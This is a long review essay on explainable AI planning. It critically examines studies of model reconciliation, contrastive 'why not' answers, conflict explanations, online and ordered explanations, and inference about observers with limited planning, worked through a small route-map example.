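The clearest result is that people who answered correctly were faster with the simplest version, taking 238 seconds on average compared with 394 with the full model. An overall test showed differences in time between the six groups (p = 0.003). Sreedharan and colleagues then compared the simplest version with each of the other five and found three differences below the usual threshold of 0.05, but they report no correction for multiple comparisons. A standard correction would lower the threshold to 0.01. The differences from the full model (p = 0.0004) and from the version without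 local approximation (p = 0.002) would still be significant, but the difference from the version with no facts dropped (p = 0.029) would not.

Part of the 156-second gap between the two groups must be reading time. The full version is about 3,100 characters, or roughly 500 words, longer than the simplest one, and many people would take about two minutes to read that much. Length can't be the only influence, though. The version without local approximation described the same model as the one that kept the original goal and was slightly shorter, but people who answered correctly took about two minutes longer with it.

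The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the paper suggests. Sreedharan and colleagues describe the fall from 22 correct answers to 18 as drastic, but they kept fewer people in the group with the full model. Among those they kept, 81% answered correctly with the simplest version and 86% with the full model. Of the 30 people assigned to each group, 22 answered correctly with the simplest version and 18 with the full model. That favours the simplest version, as we would expect if the long text made people run out of time, but a difference of four people in groups of this size could easily be chance.

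The group that kept the original goal had the lowest accuracy, with 17 correct out of 24. Its sample journey continued all the way to the flight. Sreedharan and colleagues think that reasoning over more steps led people to wrong conclusions. That would fit psychologists' findings on limited look-ahead, although the numbers are again small. The low accuracy also makes this group's short mean time harder to interpret, because the mean covers only the people who succeeded.

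With the simplest version, 23 of 27 people (85%) were satisfied, compared with 19 of 21 (90%) with the full model. The researchers suggest that the long explanation may have impressed people even though it slowed them down. The difference is too small to establish that, but satisfaction clearly did not increase with speed.

The study did not measure how well each participant could plan, and none of them knew the task beforehand. It therefore supports the modest claim that people find a correct answer sooner when an explanation leaves out what they don't need.

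### Do they help a computer?

Sreedharan and colleagues also ran their search on 63 problems in seven domains. They measured the size of each model and how long a standard solver took before and after simplification. The averages were:

| Domain | Size before and after | Solving time before and after (seconds) | Time to find the simplification (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 67 → 25 | 1.65 → 1.22 | 97 |
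| Elevators | 75 → 8 | 58 → 1.09 | 9.7 |
| Zenotravel | 81 → 26 | 534 → 1.26 | 11,357 |
| Bottleneck | 145 → 116 | 60 → 1.62 | 56 |
| Horizon-constrained Blocksworld | 115 → 63 | 1.03 → 0.88 | 6,477 |
| Drive | 422 → 51 | 0.06 → 0.13 | 1.3 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 77 → 19 | 54 → 0.17 | 12 |

Every model became smaller, and in six of the seven domains it also became faster to solve. In Drive, solving time roughly doubled even though the model shrank by almost nine-tenths. In Bottleneck, the model shrank by only a fifth but took a small fraction of the original time to solve. Size and solving time could both be used to measure the observer's effort, but they can give different results even when measuring a computer's effort.

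In four domains, finding the simplification took longer than solving the original problem. In Zenotravel, an air travel planning domain, it took more than three hours for problems that the solver finished in about nine minutes. In the constrained version of Blocksworld, it took 1.8 hours for problems that took about a second to solve. An engineer who wants to know why a factory schedule is impossible might accept that delay, but somebody waiting beside a robot would not.

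The questions in these tests were also fairly easy. The only question about cost was why no policy costs less than 5. As the route map shows, explaining why the cost can't be below a low limit can take much less detail than explaining this for a limit close to the true minimum. Explaining why a plan is the best available could therefore require larger models than these.

### Policies that a system has learned

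The framework requires a planning model that a person can read, with named facts such as "has a whisk" and actions with explicit requirements. It also assumes that the system plans optimally. Many systems meet neither condition. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards, and it may never represent what its actions require. Sreedharan and colleagues note that researchers can learn a readable model of such a system separately and then simplify that model. But they warn that translating a system into understandable terms does not necessarily make it simpler.

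Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, change a model of the agent's environment instead. Their example is a taxi that drives to a fuel station when the observer expects it to go straight to its passenger. A separate program looks for a change that would make the taxi behave as she expects:

1. Make one change to the environment, such as letting the taxi drive through walls.
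2. Train the agent again in the changed environment.
3. Compare its new behaviour with what the observer expected.
4. If they differ, try another change or a combination of changes.

The taxi still takes the detour when it can drive through walls, so the walls do not explain it. When the program removes the need for fuel, the taxi goes straight to the passenger, so the observer may not know about the fuel. If several changes work, the program selects the smallest. Some of its changes, including dropping facts and removing chance, resemble those in the 2025 framework. Finkelstein and colleagues use them to find a model in which the agent chooses the foil, whereas Sreedharan and colleagues look for a simpler model in which the foil still fails.

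Repeated training makes this slow, since the agents trained for at least 600,000 episodes in each environment. Finkelstein and colleagues reduced the work by starting from the policy the agent had already learned and testing groups of changes together. In tests on 12 environments, the fastest version sometimes took less than a seventh of the time an exhaustive search needed. It matched at least 84% of the expected behaviour, on average, in every environment with one agent. The method also needs some readable description of the environment, and for three environments the researchers first had to learn part of that description from experience.

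No people took part in these tests. The simulated observer planned optimally with an incomplete or inaccurate model, so the experiments cover false beliefs but not limited planning. An observer who knew about the fuel but forgot it would expect the same route, and the explanation might help her too. But if she considered every constraint and only failed to look far enough ahead, removing a constraint might never reproduce the route she expected, or might reproduce it for a reason unrelated to her mistake. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that later versions could take the expected behaviour from real users or from models of human reasoning.

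## Can answers to “why not” questions do the searching for the observer?

A simpler model gives the observer less to search, but she still has to search it herself. The system could instead take the alternative she asks about, find the best plan of that kind, and show it to her. Krarup and colleagues describe such a system in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*.

### Planning again under a constraint

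The system answers a question in six steps:

1. The observer picks a type of question from a short list and fills in the details, such as "Why is the road from S to A not used, rather than being used?"
2. The system turns the question into a constraint and adds it to the planning model. Any plan for the new model is also a plan for the old one.
3. The original planner solves the new task.
4. A separate program checks the new plan against the original model.
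5. The observer sees both plans side by side, with their costs. Colours mark the actions that the new plan adds, drops or moves.
6. She stops, or asks another question about either plan.

The system answers "Why not go through A?" by adding the fact "the robot has taken the road to A" to the model and requiring it in the goal. The fact is false at the start, and only driving from S to A makes it true. The planner then returns S-A-G, which has a cost of 10, while the robot's route has a cost of 8.

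The one-step observer was missing that total of 10. To answer her, the system only requires that she and the planner use the same names for actions and objects. It doesn't need a mental model or assume that she plans well. The answer could also help an observer who thinks that A-G costs 5, if the display lists each road's cost and she notices the 9.

A planner can satisfy a constraint without doing what the observer had in mind. In an example by Krarup and colleagues, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, deliver two pallets in about 20 minutes, and a user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4. When the planner must include this action, Tom sets up shelf 4, but the shelf is never used and the delivery takes 23 minutes. The user learns only that an unnecessary action adds three minutes. A stricter constraint requires the suggested action to contribute to a goal through a chain of later actions.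 The planner then has Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and pick it up again, and the plan takes 29 minutes.

The extra planning is usually quick. For each of the 12 standard test problems, the median increase in planning time was below four seconds. After 12 constraints in a row, the planner could still solve 20 of 30 problems within five minutes.

The evidence that people benefit is thin. Krarup and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to use the system to understand the warehouse plan. All of them could ask questions and see the alternative plans, but only half saw the differences and costs highlighted. That half rated the explanations higher, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3. The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁷ is too small for a t-value of 5.57 if each person counts once, so the test probably treated each person's several ratings as independent. The study also compared two displays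 of the same answers, and it measured satisfaction rather than whether people could recognise a good plan. One participant wanted "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else", which a single alternative plan can't provide.

### Wishes that exclude one another

Rebecca Eifler and colleagues developed an approach that describes what all plans of a certain kind have in common. As Chakraborti and colleagues summarise it, the user asks about properties a plan might have, and the answer lists other properties that would follow from them.

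*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a version of this with a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match both take up the evening, so they form a *conflict*, a set of wishes that no plan can satisfy together, though dropping any one of them lets a plan satisfy the rest. A *correction* is a set of wishes to give up so that a plan can satisfy all the others, with nothing given up unnecessarily. Here, the parent can give up either dinner or the match.

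On the route map, suppose the observer wants a route that goes through A, costs at most 9 and uses at most two roads. S-A-G meets the first and third wishes, and S-B-C-G meets only the second. The cost limit conflicts with going through A, and it also conflicts with using at most two roads. She can give up the cost limit, or keep it and give up the other two wishes.

If she asks why S-B-C-G doesn't go through A, the system looks for conflicts between that wish and the wishes the route already satisfies. It answers that going through A would cost more than 9. This is true of every route through A, including any she hasn't noticed, whereas an alternative plan shows her only one such route.

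The system has to do a lot of work to find the conflicts. With 19 wishes there are 524,288 possible combinations, and the number of conflicts can also grow exponentially. The answer covers only wishes that somebody has listed, and it doesn't explain why two wishes conflict. A parent can easily work out that dinner and the match are at the same time, but the reason for a conflict in a factory schedule may be much harder to see.

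### What examples, proofs and counterfactuals spare the observer

Sreedharan and colleagues suggest helping people who reason less well than the system by giving them an explanatory witness, which they describe as a specific example of how a solution has the property in question. Partial proofs and counterfactuals can serve the same purpose, but each type saves the observer a different kind of work.

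An example saves her from inventing a plan. She only has to follow S-A-G to see that the robot could go through A at a cost of 10. One example can show that something is possible, but not that nothing better exists, unless she can see that there are no other cases to consider.

With a partial proof, the observer doesn't have to compare plans one at a time. For example, the cost of the road from A to G is enough to rule out every route through A, even if a hundred roads led to A. But this argument depends on a convenient fact about the map, and many tasks have no such fact.

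A counterfactual saves the observer from working out which detail matters. For example, if the road from A to G cost less than 7, the route through A would be the cheapest. For tasks with no solution, Chakraborti and colleagues describe "excuses", which are changes to the starting facts that would make the task possible. When all three roads into G are flooded, one excuse is "The robot could get there if the road from C were open." Opening the road from A or the road from D would also work, but an observer who hears only about C may assume that the other two are already open. Designers can assign costs to the changes so that the system ranks some excuses above others, but it would still need to tell her that there are several.

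A certificate of unsolvability is a complete, computer-checkable proof that no plan can reach the goal. The certificate gives a set of states, and the checker confirms that the set contains the starting state, that no action leads out of the set, and that the goal is not true in any of its states. For the flooded map, the set is S, A, B, C and D. Each of the four open roads leads from one of these places to another, so the robot can never reach G.

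A person can check five places, but in a larger task the set could contain hundreds of millions of states. The certificate might store the set as a binary decision diagram, a branching chart of yes-or-no tests that a program can process efficiently. Reading it would take an ordinary user more work than the certificate was supposed to save her. It also wouldn't show which few facts make the task impossible, or what she could change. Chakraborti and colleagues include AI assistants among those that could use certificates. A user could still benefit indirectly, by trusting a simple checking program instead of a complicated planner.

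### A chat window compared with a fixed menu

Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether people make better use of conflict explanations when they can ask for them in ordinary language. Their system uses several copies of a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to interpret questions, suggest new ones and put the answers into words. A conventional planner works out which wishes are compatible.

The 131 participants had 15 minutes to choose from 19 activities for a family's day. Each activity was worth one to three points, and there were 224 conflicts and 313 corrections among them. The best compatible selection was worth 27 points. Only the participants knew the point values, so the system could explain the conflicts but couldn't choose the activities for them. Participants received £4.20 plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their score. One group used the chat system, while the other chose from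 a fixed list of question types and received template answers.

| | Language model | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average best score | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached 27 points | 10 | 9 |
| Average time (minutes) | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Average questions per person | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The two groups did about equally well. People who used the language model asked half as many questions, but a single question could trigger several queries to the planner, for a total of about 42 queries per person. They also rated the explanations significantly more helpful than the other group did.

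Fouilhé and colleagues give some importance to a correlation within the chat group, where people who asked more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.33). They found no such correlation in the template group. The questions may have helped, but more motivated people may have both asked more questions and tried harder.

Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the chat questions by hand and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not check whether it accurately put the planner's answers into words. They included no group without explanations because an earlier study by Eifler and colleagues had found conflict explanations more effective than none. Participants never saw a plan, so the study shows how people choose between incompatible wishes, which is only part of understanding why a planner chose a particular sequence of actions.

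### Testing an explanation on a simulated listener

A system that can explain a plan in several ways would benefit from predicting which explanation will help most. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, estimate this by simulating someone trying to follow the explanation. In their first experiment, 50 people wrote directions to a hidden treasure on each of 24 maps, for a listener who could see only the nearby squares.

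A language model then translated each set of directions into two kinds of guidance for a simulated walker: which moves to favour at each place, and how promising each place is. The directions received the score

U = −α × replanning − β × path length + γ × success rate.

Replanning is the average number of times the walker had to request a new translation, and path length is the length of its shortest successful attempt. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts.

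For each map, Zhou and colleagues selected directions with a high, a medium and a low score and tested them on new groups of people. Fifty people rated the directions and found the higher-scoring ones more helpful. Another 50 looked for the treasure without directions, and 150 looked for it with them. Directions shortened people's paths by about 7.7 steps on average, and each increase in score, from low to medium or from medium to high, saved roughly 3.7 steps. Shorter directions were not reliably rated as more helpful, which is a problem for any method that scores explanations by length alone.

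People gave a rating of 25 to directions that described only where the treasure was, 62 to directions that described only what to do, and 64 to directions that described both. The last two ratings were not significantly different overall, but including both helped more on harder maps. If the same is true of plans, an observer might benefit from hearing what each part of an alternative is supposed to achieve, as well as its steps.

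These were directions for getting somewhere, not answers to "why not" questions. The listeners couldn't see the whole map, so they lacked information as well as planning ability. The simulation's results also sometimes differed from people's ratings. The simulated listener had trouble following 15 sets of directions, averaging 35 words, that people found very helpful. Another 19 sets, averaging 17 words, worked well in the simulation but did not get high ratings from people. A system that relied on this simulated listener might reject explanations that people would understand.

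### Questions the observer doesn't think to ask

Krarup and colleagues assume that a user can look at a plan and find a question whose answer will explain part of the disagreement. But someone who considers few plans will also think of few alternatives to ask about.

For example, the observer who considers only routes with two roads can ask "Why not through A?" when the navigation program proposes S-D-G. The answer is a route with the same cost, so she has no reason to reject the proposal.

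If she had asked "Why take the road to D?", the system would have banned that road, planned again and found S-B-C-G at a cost of 8. She could have asked this without thinking of any other route. When she questions a step of the proposed plan, the planner searches all the plans without that step, whereas when she proposes an alternative, it searches only the plans that contain it.

A few questions of the second kind can cover every alternative. This follows from the definitions and is not a published result. Suppose that π works in the planning model M and does not repeat any action. Every other working plan either leaves out at least one action in π, or contains them all and costs at least as much as π, because every action has a positive cost. π is therefore optimal exactly when, for every action *a* in π,

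cost(π, M) ≤ best(M without *a*),

where the right-hand side is the lowest cost of any plan that does not use *a*, or infinity if there is none. The van makes ten drives, one to each address. Ten questions would therefore cover every other order, although the passenger could never think of them all.

These answers come from the same planner that made the plan. If the passenger trusts it to find the best order without a particular drive, she could also have trusted it to find the best order originally. If she doesn't trust it, its failure to find a better order is only weak evidence that none exists. The questions are still useful with an imperfect planner, because a constraint can lead it to a better plan that it missed, as happened in the tests by Krarup and colleagues. But in those tests the planner returned nothing within the time limit for 30 of the 120 questions that banned an action.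 Some of the banned actions may have been necessary, but the planner did not prove it.

People do ask this kind of question. In another study by Krarup and colleagues, 15 people watched videos of three plans and asked 168 questions. The most common type, with 75 questions, was about why the plan used a particular action. Another 52 were about why it did not use a particular action, either at all or in place of another. The researchers count about 90% of the questions as contrastive, but this includes the 75, which they interpret as asking why the planner did not leave the action out.

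The participants in that study knew that their task was to ask questions, but in the search-and-rescue experiment, people often did not ask for an explanation when model reconciliation predicted that they should. Fouilhé and colleagues had a similar problem in a pilot study, where users struggled to think of questions and asked only a few kinds, so they added a program that suggests up to three questions at a time. It often suggested asking whether any other activities could be added while keeping those already chosen. The system answers this by checking each remaining activity, so the user doesn't have to name one.

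About 62% of the 1,679 questions in the chat group came from these suggestions. The total presumably includes questions from the practice task, since 66 people asking 11.4 questions each would produce only about 750. We can't tell from the study whether the suggestions helped people, because the template group also had ready-made questions to choose from.

Krarup and colleagues also reply that each answer can prompt the next question. An observer who sees S-B-C-G for the first time can then ask about the roads from B and C. But this only helps if her first question leads the planner to something new. A system could also ban each step of its own plan in turn, without waiting for her to ask, and show her the best alternative it finds. For the robot's route, that would be S-A-G or S-D-G, which both cost 10. The system would have to solve one more planning problem for each step, and it would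 still need to choose which alternative to show. The models of limited planning could help with that choice. For example, the one-step observer expects the robot to drive to A, so the system could show her S-A-G.

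## When should the system explain in steps or choose an easier plan?

A correct explanation can contain more than the observer can take in at once. The system can give her each piece when she needs it. It can also choose a plan that needs less explaining, even if that plan is less efficient.

### Explaining just before a surprising action

*Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) splits an explanation into parts and delivers them while the robot carries out its plan. In the paper's example, a voice assistant helps a man get ready for work. When it suggests instant coffee, it mentions that he has no coffee beans; when it suggests a light breakfast, that he has an early meeting; and when he needs to call a taxi, that his car is broken.

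Each part is a set of true corrections to the mental model. The method has three versions, which require different things each time the robot acts:

- **Matching the beginning of the plan.** After the corrections so far, the plan the observer expects must start with every action the robot has taken and the one it is about to take.
- **Matching the next action.** Only the next action has to be the one she expects. This suits somebody too busy to reconsider earlier actions.
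- **Matching any optimal plan.** At least one optimal plan in her model must start with the robot's actions. The other two versions assume that there is only one optimal plan.

The first version finds the parts as follows:

1. Find the optimal plan in her current mental model.
2. Find the first action where the robot's plan differs from it. The next part is due just before that action.
3. Start from the system's model and put back as many of her mistakes as possible, provided that the plan she expects still matches the robot's up to and including that action. This must remain true whichever of those mistakes the system corrects later.
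4. Correct the mistakes that the search could not put back, then return to step 1. Stop when she expects the robot's whole plan.

Step 3 prevents a later part from making an earlier action look wrong, but it is slow. In practice, the researchers search forward from her model for the smallest set of corrections that works, and backtrack if a later part causes this problem. The system must then work out every part before the robot starts moving.

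A correction can be delayed only if the choice it justifies comes later. In the route map, the robot's only choice is at S, so splitting the explanation cannot help an observer who wrongly expects S-A-G. That observer needs the whole explanation before the first move.

In ten test problems, the smallest complete explanation contained three to six corrections, while each part of an online explanation contained 1 to 1.7 on average. Together, the parts sometimes contained more corrections than the complete explanation. In the five rover problems, for example, the version that matches only the next action needed seven or eight in total.

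The researchers then recruited 150 people to supervise a simulated Mars rover and mark which of its 30 actions were questionable. Two of the actions were random and did not belong in the plan. The instructions left out some facts, such as the rover's limited storage. Participants also had to solve three spatial puzzles. The researchers excluded people who failed to identify the random actions, which left 94 responses.

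| Explanation | People | Accuracy | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest complete, all at the start | 19 | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| Smallest complete, split at random | 19 | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| Online, beginning of the plan | 20 | 85.8% | 5.3 |
| Online, next action | 18 | 85.2% | 5.3 |
| Online, any optimal plan | 18 | 87.2% | 4.9 |

The online groups were more accurate and questioned fewer actions (p < 0.001 for both). They also reported a lower workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration (p = 0.0068). Zakershahrak and colleagues suggest that performance depended largely on the size of the parts. But timing must matter too, because the random split gave people one correction at a time and produced the worst results.

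The study doesn't show why timing helps. Because of the exclusions, most of the remaining errors must have been objections to sensible actions. A message just before an odd action may help people understand it or simply signal that the robot is doing it on purpose.

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a simpler method, in which a robot decides when to explain without working out what the observer would plan. The robot chooses its actions using explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. For each action, it has a list of the actions a person would expect next, and the list can differ between users. If the next action is not on the list, the robot first explains the beliefs and intentions behind it. For the observer who looks one step ahead, the list at S would contain only the road to A, so the robot would explain before driving to B. The drawback is that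 somebody has to supply the lists.

### Which correction should come first?

*Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (Zhang and Zakershahrak, 2019) gives the example of Amy, who wants to go to an outlet store. Her friend Monica tells her that the car is ready, then that the rain will stop, and then that the shops are closed for a holiday. It would have been better to tell Amy about the holiday first. The paper's method orders the messages so that the listener's best plan, or its cost, changes as little as possible from one message to the next.

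These two measures can conflict. Take the observer who believes that A-G costs 5, S-D costs 3 and D-G costs 20, and suppose the system will correct all three beliefs. She initially expects S-A-G, at a cost of 6.

| Order of corrections | Best route after each | Its cost |
|---|---|---|
| A-G, S-D, D-G | S-B-C-G, S-B-C-G, S-B-C-G | 8, 8, 8 |
| D-G, A-G, S-D | S-A-G, S-D-G, S-B-C-G | 6, 7, 8 |

The cost changes by a total of 2 in both orders. Zhang and Zakershahrak also consider squaring each change to discourage sudden jumps, which favours the second order (2 compared with 4). But she has to change her mind about the route twice in the second order and only once in the first.

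Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020), in *Order Matters*, learned from people which changes to count. Participants told a trapped person about hazards one at a time, and the researchers fitted a scoring rule to the orders the participants chose. In a task set in an earthquake-damaged office, the rule matched 23 of 27 responses not used to fit it. In a second task, set in a damaged nuclear plant, two measures of how much the plan changed had weights of 0.44 and 0.46, while the change in plan cost had a weight of 0.04. The positions of the hazards mattered almost as much as changes to the plan, with weights of 0.35 to 0.41.

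Zakershahrak and colleagues conclude that listeners revise their plans during an explanation rather than at the end. This is plausible, but the orders came from people giving explanations, so they are only indirect evidence about listeners.

New participants then played the trapped person. When they heard the hazards in the learned order, 26 of 27 found the right plan, compared with 41 of 48 for a random order and 8 of 12 for an order based on distance from the start. Workload scores were 41.9, 52.5 and 58.4, respectively. The difference in workload was significant, but the difference in success between the learned and random orders could easily be chance. The researchers used only 87 of 163 responses, leaving out anyone who took more than four minutes. A confusing order could have slowed people down, so the exclusions may have distorted the comparison.

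### Taking the route the observer expects

The robot can avoid explaining S-B-C-G by taking S-A-G, if that is what the observer expects. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, choose the plan and the explanation together. The plan has to work in the system's model and be optimal in the corrected mental model. Among the combinations that qualify, their method minimises

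number of corrections + α × extra cost of the plan,

where the extra cost is measured against the system's optimal plan. The designer sets α, which determines how much the extra cost counts. If one correction is as costly to the robot as e units of travel, then α = 1/e, and the method is minimising e × corrections + extra cost.

For the observer with three wrong costs, the choices are:

| Route | Corrections needed | Extra cost | Total if e = 1 | Total if e = 3 |
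|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-B-C-G | 1 (A-G) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| S-A-G | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| S-D-G | 2 (A-G and D-G) | 2 | 4 | 8 |

S-A-G costs 2 more than the best route, so it is the better choice only if explaining the best route costs more than 2. The threshold for each correction depends on the kind of explanation. An explanation that would still hold after further true corrections must also correct S-D. It then contains two corrections, so S-A-G is the better choice once each costs more than 1.

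The threshold also depends on how often the robot makes the trip, although the formula covers only a single trip. Over ten trips, taking S-A-G would add 20 to the total plan cost, while an observer who remembers the explanation needs to hear it only once. Adapting the plan therefore makes more sense with a passing stranger than with a regular teammate.

The search for the best combination works like the search for a minimal explanation, but it also scores the optimal plan of each model it examines. It stops when it reaches a model whose optimal plan is also optimal for the robot, and returns the combination with the best score. On the route map, the search can stop after correcting A-G.

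Setting α to zero gives the plan that needs the least explanation, but even that plan may need some, because the plan the observer expects may be impossible. In a search-and-rescue demonstration, rubble blocked the path the commander expected. The robot could take its own best path and make three corrections, or clear a different passage at a high cost and make only one.

The earlier search-and-rescue study with 27 participants gives an idea of the size of the trade-off. On average, the robot's optimal plans cost 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, while Chakraborti and colleagues' compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one. The plans that already looked optimal on the participant's map cost 16 and needed none. Avoiding explanation altogether therefore nearly tripled the cost, though this comparison is rough because the averages come from different sets of maps.

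### Letting actions do some of the explaining

A robot that opens a door shows anyone watching that the door was not locked. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) includes such effects in the planning model, so ordinary actions can change the observer's beliefs as well as the world. For each fact about the task, the model has a second fact that records whether the observer believes it. It also has a switch for each possible correction to the observer's model, and messages are actions, with their own costs, that flip these switches. An ordinary planner can then decide what to do and what to say in one plan, although the researchers add a test that rejects any plan that isn't optimal in the observer's corrected model.

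In the researchers' example, most of the robot's actions cost 10. When a message costs 1, the robot takes its optimal route and sends the observer two messages, one that a path is clear and one that another is blocked. When a message costs 100, the robot instead goes through a door that the observer believes is locked. She can see the door open, so the robot only has to tell her about the blocked path. When the researchers replace the optimality test with a penalty, the robot leaves out that message too.

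This approach solved 39 of 75 test problems within the time limit, compared with 22 for a version of the earlier search. But while seeing a door open corrects an observer's belief about the door, it doesn't help them compare the routes on either side.

### Counting the observer's effort

All these methods except the lists of expected actions assume an observer who plans optimally. The online and ordering methods use an optimal planner to predict how she will react to each part of the message. She still has to compare whole plans to see that even the first action is right, so splitting the message does not break her planning into smaller steps. The balancing method explicitly assumes she has the same computing power as the robot, and the test in *Expectation-Aware Planning* in effect assumes this too.

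This assumption can lead to a bad choice of plan. On the map with the fourth route, the observer thinks S-E-F-H-G costs 6, but it costs 12. Under the balancing method, the robot can correct her belief about H-G and take S-B-C-G, or say nothing and take the fourth route at an extra cost of 4. If a correction costs more than 4, it takes the fourth route. But an observer who never considers routes with more than three roads already expects S-B-C-G, so the robot would add 4 to its cost by taking a route she does not expect.

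Chakraborti and colleagues attribute some of the unnecessary requests for explanation in their study to the burden on people who are not optimal planners, and say that the formula should include the difficulty of analysing plans and explanations. The later version of their paper, *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning* (2019), uses the length of an explanation to represent both the burden of sending it and the effort of understanding it. Sreedharan and colleagues say that the burden of an explanation may include the listener's computation, and that people with limited ability to infer need help beyond corrections. None of these researchers work out what would change if effort were measured separately from length, so the rest of this argument is inference.

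The system could minimise

extra cost of the plan + cost of sending the explanation + cost of the observer's reasoning.

For the observer who looks only one step ahead, the existing formula gives S-B-C-G with no explanation. Suppose instead that each statement costs 0.5 to send and each addition or comparison costs her 0.6:

| What the robot does | Extra cost | Sending | Reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
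| Takes S-B-C-G, says "A-G costs 9" | 0 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Takes S-B-C-G, says "A-G alone costs 9, and my whole route costs 8" | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Takes S-A-G, says nothing | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

After the first message, she has to do three additions and one comparison. After the second, she has to do only one comparison, if she accepts the total of 8. If the robot could send only the first message, it should take the route she expects, even though she has no false beliefs. If it can send the longer second message, it should take the best route and explain it.

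The plan would also no longer have to be optimal in her corrected model, as long as she finds no better plan among those she considers. This would avoid the mistake with the fourth route.

The numbers in the table are invented, and a real system would have to estimate them. The simulated listener built by Zhou and colleagues could be a starting point, because its score includes a penalty for having to replan. Removing that penalty made the score much worse at predicting how helpful people found directions, while removing path length made less difference. However, the penalty does not measure how hard a person has to think to compare two routes.

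## How can a system tell a mistaken belief from limited planning?

A system has to determine whether the observer needs her beliefs corrected or some of her reasoning done for her, and her question may not show which. On the route map, the misinformed observer believes that A-G costs 5, while the one-step observer has every cost right. Both expect the robot to drive to A, and both ask "Why not through A?" when it drives to B. The reply that A-G costs 9 corrects the misinformed observer's mistake but gives the one-step observer no new information.

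### Asking for another prediction

The system could ask her to predict the robot's route on a different map. Suppose it tells her that the road from S to A is closed, that S-D now costs 3 and that D-G now costs 9. Two routes are left:

| Route | Cost of first road | Total |
|---|---|---|
| S-D-G | 3 | 12 |
| S-B-C-G | 4 | 8 |

A person who compares whole routes should expect the robot to go to B, while one who looks only one step ahead should expect it to go to D. The first person's beliefs about A-G shouldn't change her prediction, because neither route uses that road.

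People make slips, so her answer is evidence and not proof. Suppose a one-step observer would answer D with probability 0.9 and a misinformed observer with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by the probability it gave to her answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Her original prediction was equally likely under both explanations, so it leaves them at 0.5 each. If she now answers D,

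P(one-step | D) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

If she gives the one-step answer on another map with the same probabilities, the figure rises to about 0.95. If she had answered B on the map with the closed road, the probability that she was misinformed would have risen to about 0.89.

The calculation depends on having the right list of explanations. She might have both problems. She might also have missed the announcement about D-G and still think it costs 4. S-D-G would then seem to cost 7, and she would expect D even if she compared the whole routes correctly. For any route that never visits a place twice, some set of costs makes it the cheapest, so a single prediction cannot rule out every false belief. The system has to judge which false beliefs are plausible, or collect several predictions that depend on the same few roads.

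The system could ask the observer what A-G costs. Asking is easy with seven roads but not with thousands of facts, and it can also change how she plans. If she knew about the roadworks on A-G but left them out of her planning, she would give the right cost, and the question might remind her to include them. The system would then record a correct belief without learning why she had been puzzled.

### Inferring how far somebody searched

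Bayes' rule needs a probability for each choice under each explanation, and real people do not all look exactly one step ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a more flexible model, in which a system watches a person act and tries to infer her goal. The person searches for a plan until her search budget runs out, carries out the partial plan she has found, and plans again when it ends or something unexpected happens.

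The model describes this as a series of random draws, where "~" means "drawn from":

- Goal: g ~ P(g)
- Plan at time t: p_t ~ P(p_t | s_t, p_{t−1}, g)
- Action: a_t ~ P(a_t | s_t, p_t)
- Next state: s_{t+1} ~ P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)
- What the system sees: o_{t+1} ~ P(o_{t+1} | s_{t+1})

The plan depends on the current state, the previous plan and the goal. When she needs to extend it, she draws a new budget η, the largest number of states she will examine:

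η ~ Negative-Binomial(r, q).

Here q is the probability of carrying on after each state, and she gives up the r-th time she fails to carry on. With r = 2 and q = 0.95, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used in their main tests, the average budget works out at 38 states. She chooses which state to examine next with probability

P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g)/γ),

where f is the cost of getting to s plus her estimate of the remaining cost to the goal, and γ sets how random the search is.

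Suppose that on the route map γ = 1 and she makes no estimate of the remaining cost. The f-values of the places next to S are then 1 for A, 4 for B and 6 for D, so she looks at A first with probability 0.95. If her budget runs out there, she drives to A and only then plans the rest of the trip, which costs another 9. With a larger budget, she would probably look at B next and might find the best route. The one-step observer is therefore a special case of this model.

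To infer the goal, the system would ideally add up the probabilities of all the states and plans that could lie behind what it has seen:

P(g | o_1, …, o_t) ∝ P(g) Σ Π P(o′ | s′) P(s′ | s, a) P(a | s, p) P(p | s, p_prev, g).

The product covers the time steps so far, a prime marks the following step, and the sum covers every possible sequence of states, plans and actions. There are far too many of these to list, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use an approximate method called Sequential Inverse Plan Search:

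1. Start with a collection of guesses, each with its own goal.
2. When the person acts, extend a guessed plan only if it does not already cover that moment.
3. Give more weight to guesses that predicted what she did.
4. If a few guesses hold most of the weight, copy the good ones and drop the poor ones. Then try changing a guess's goal, or replanning from near the point where it went wrong.

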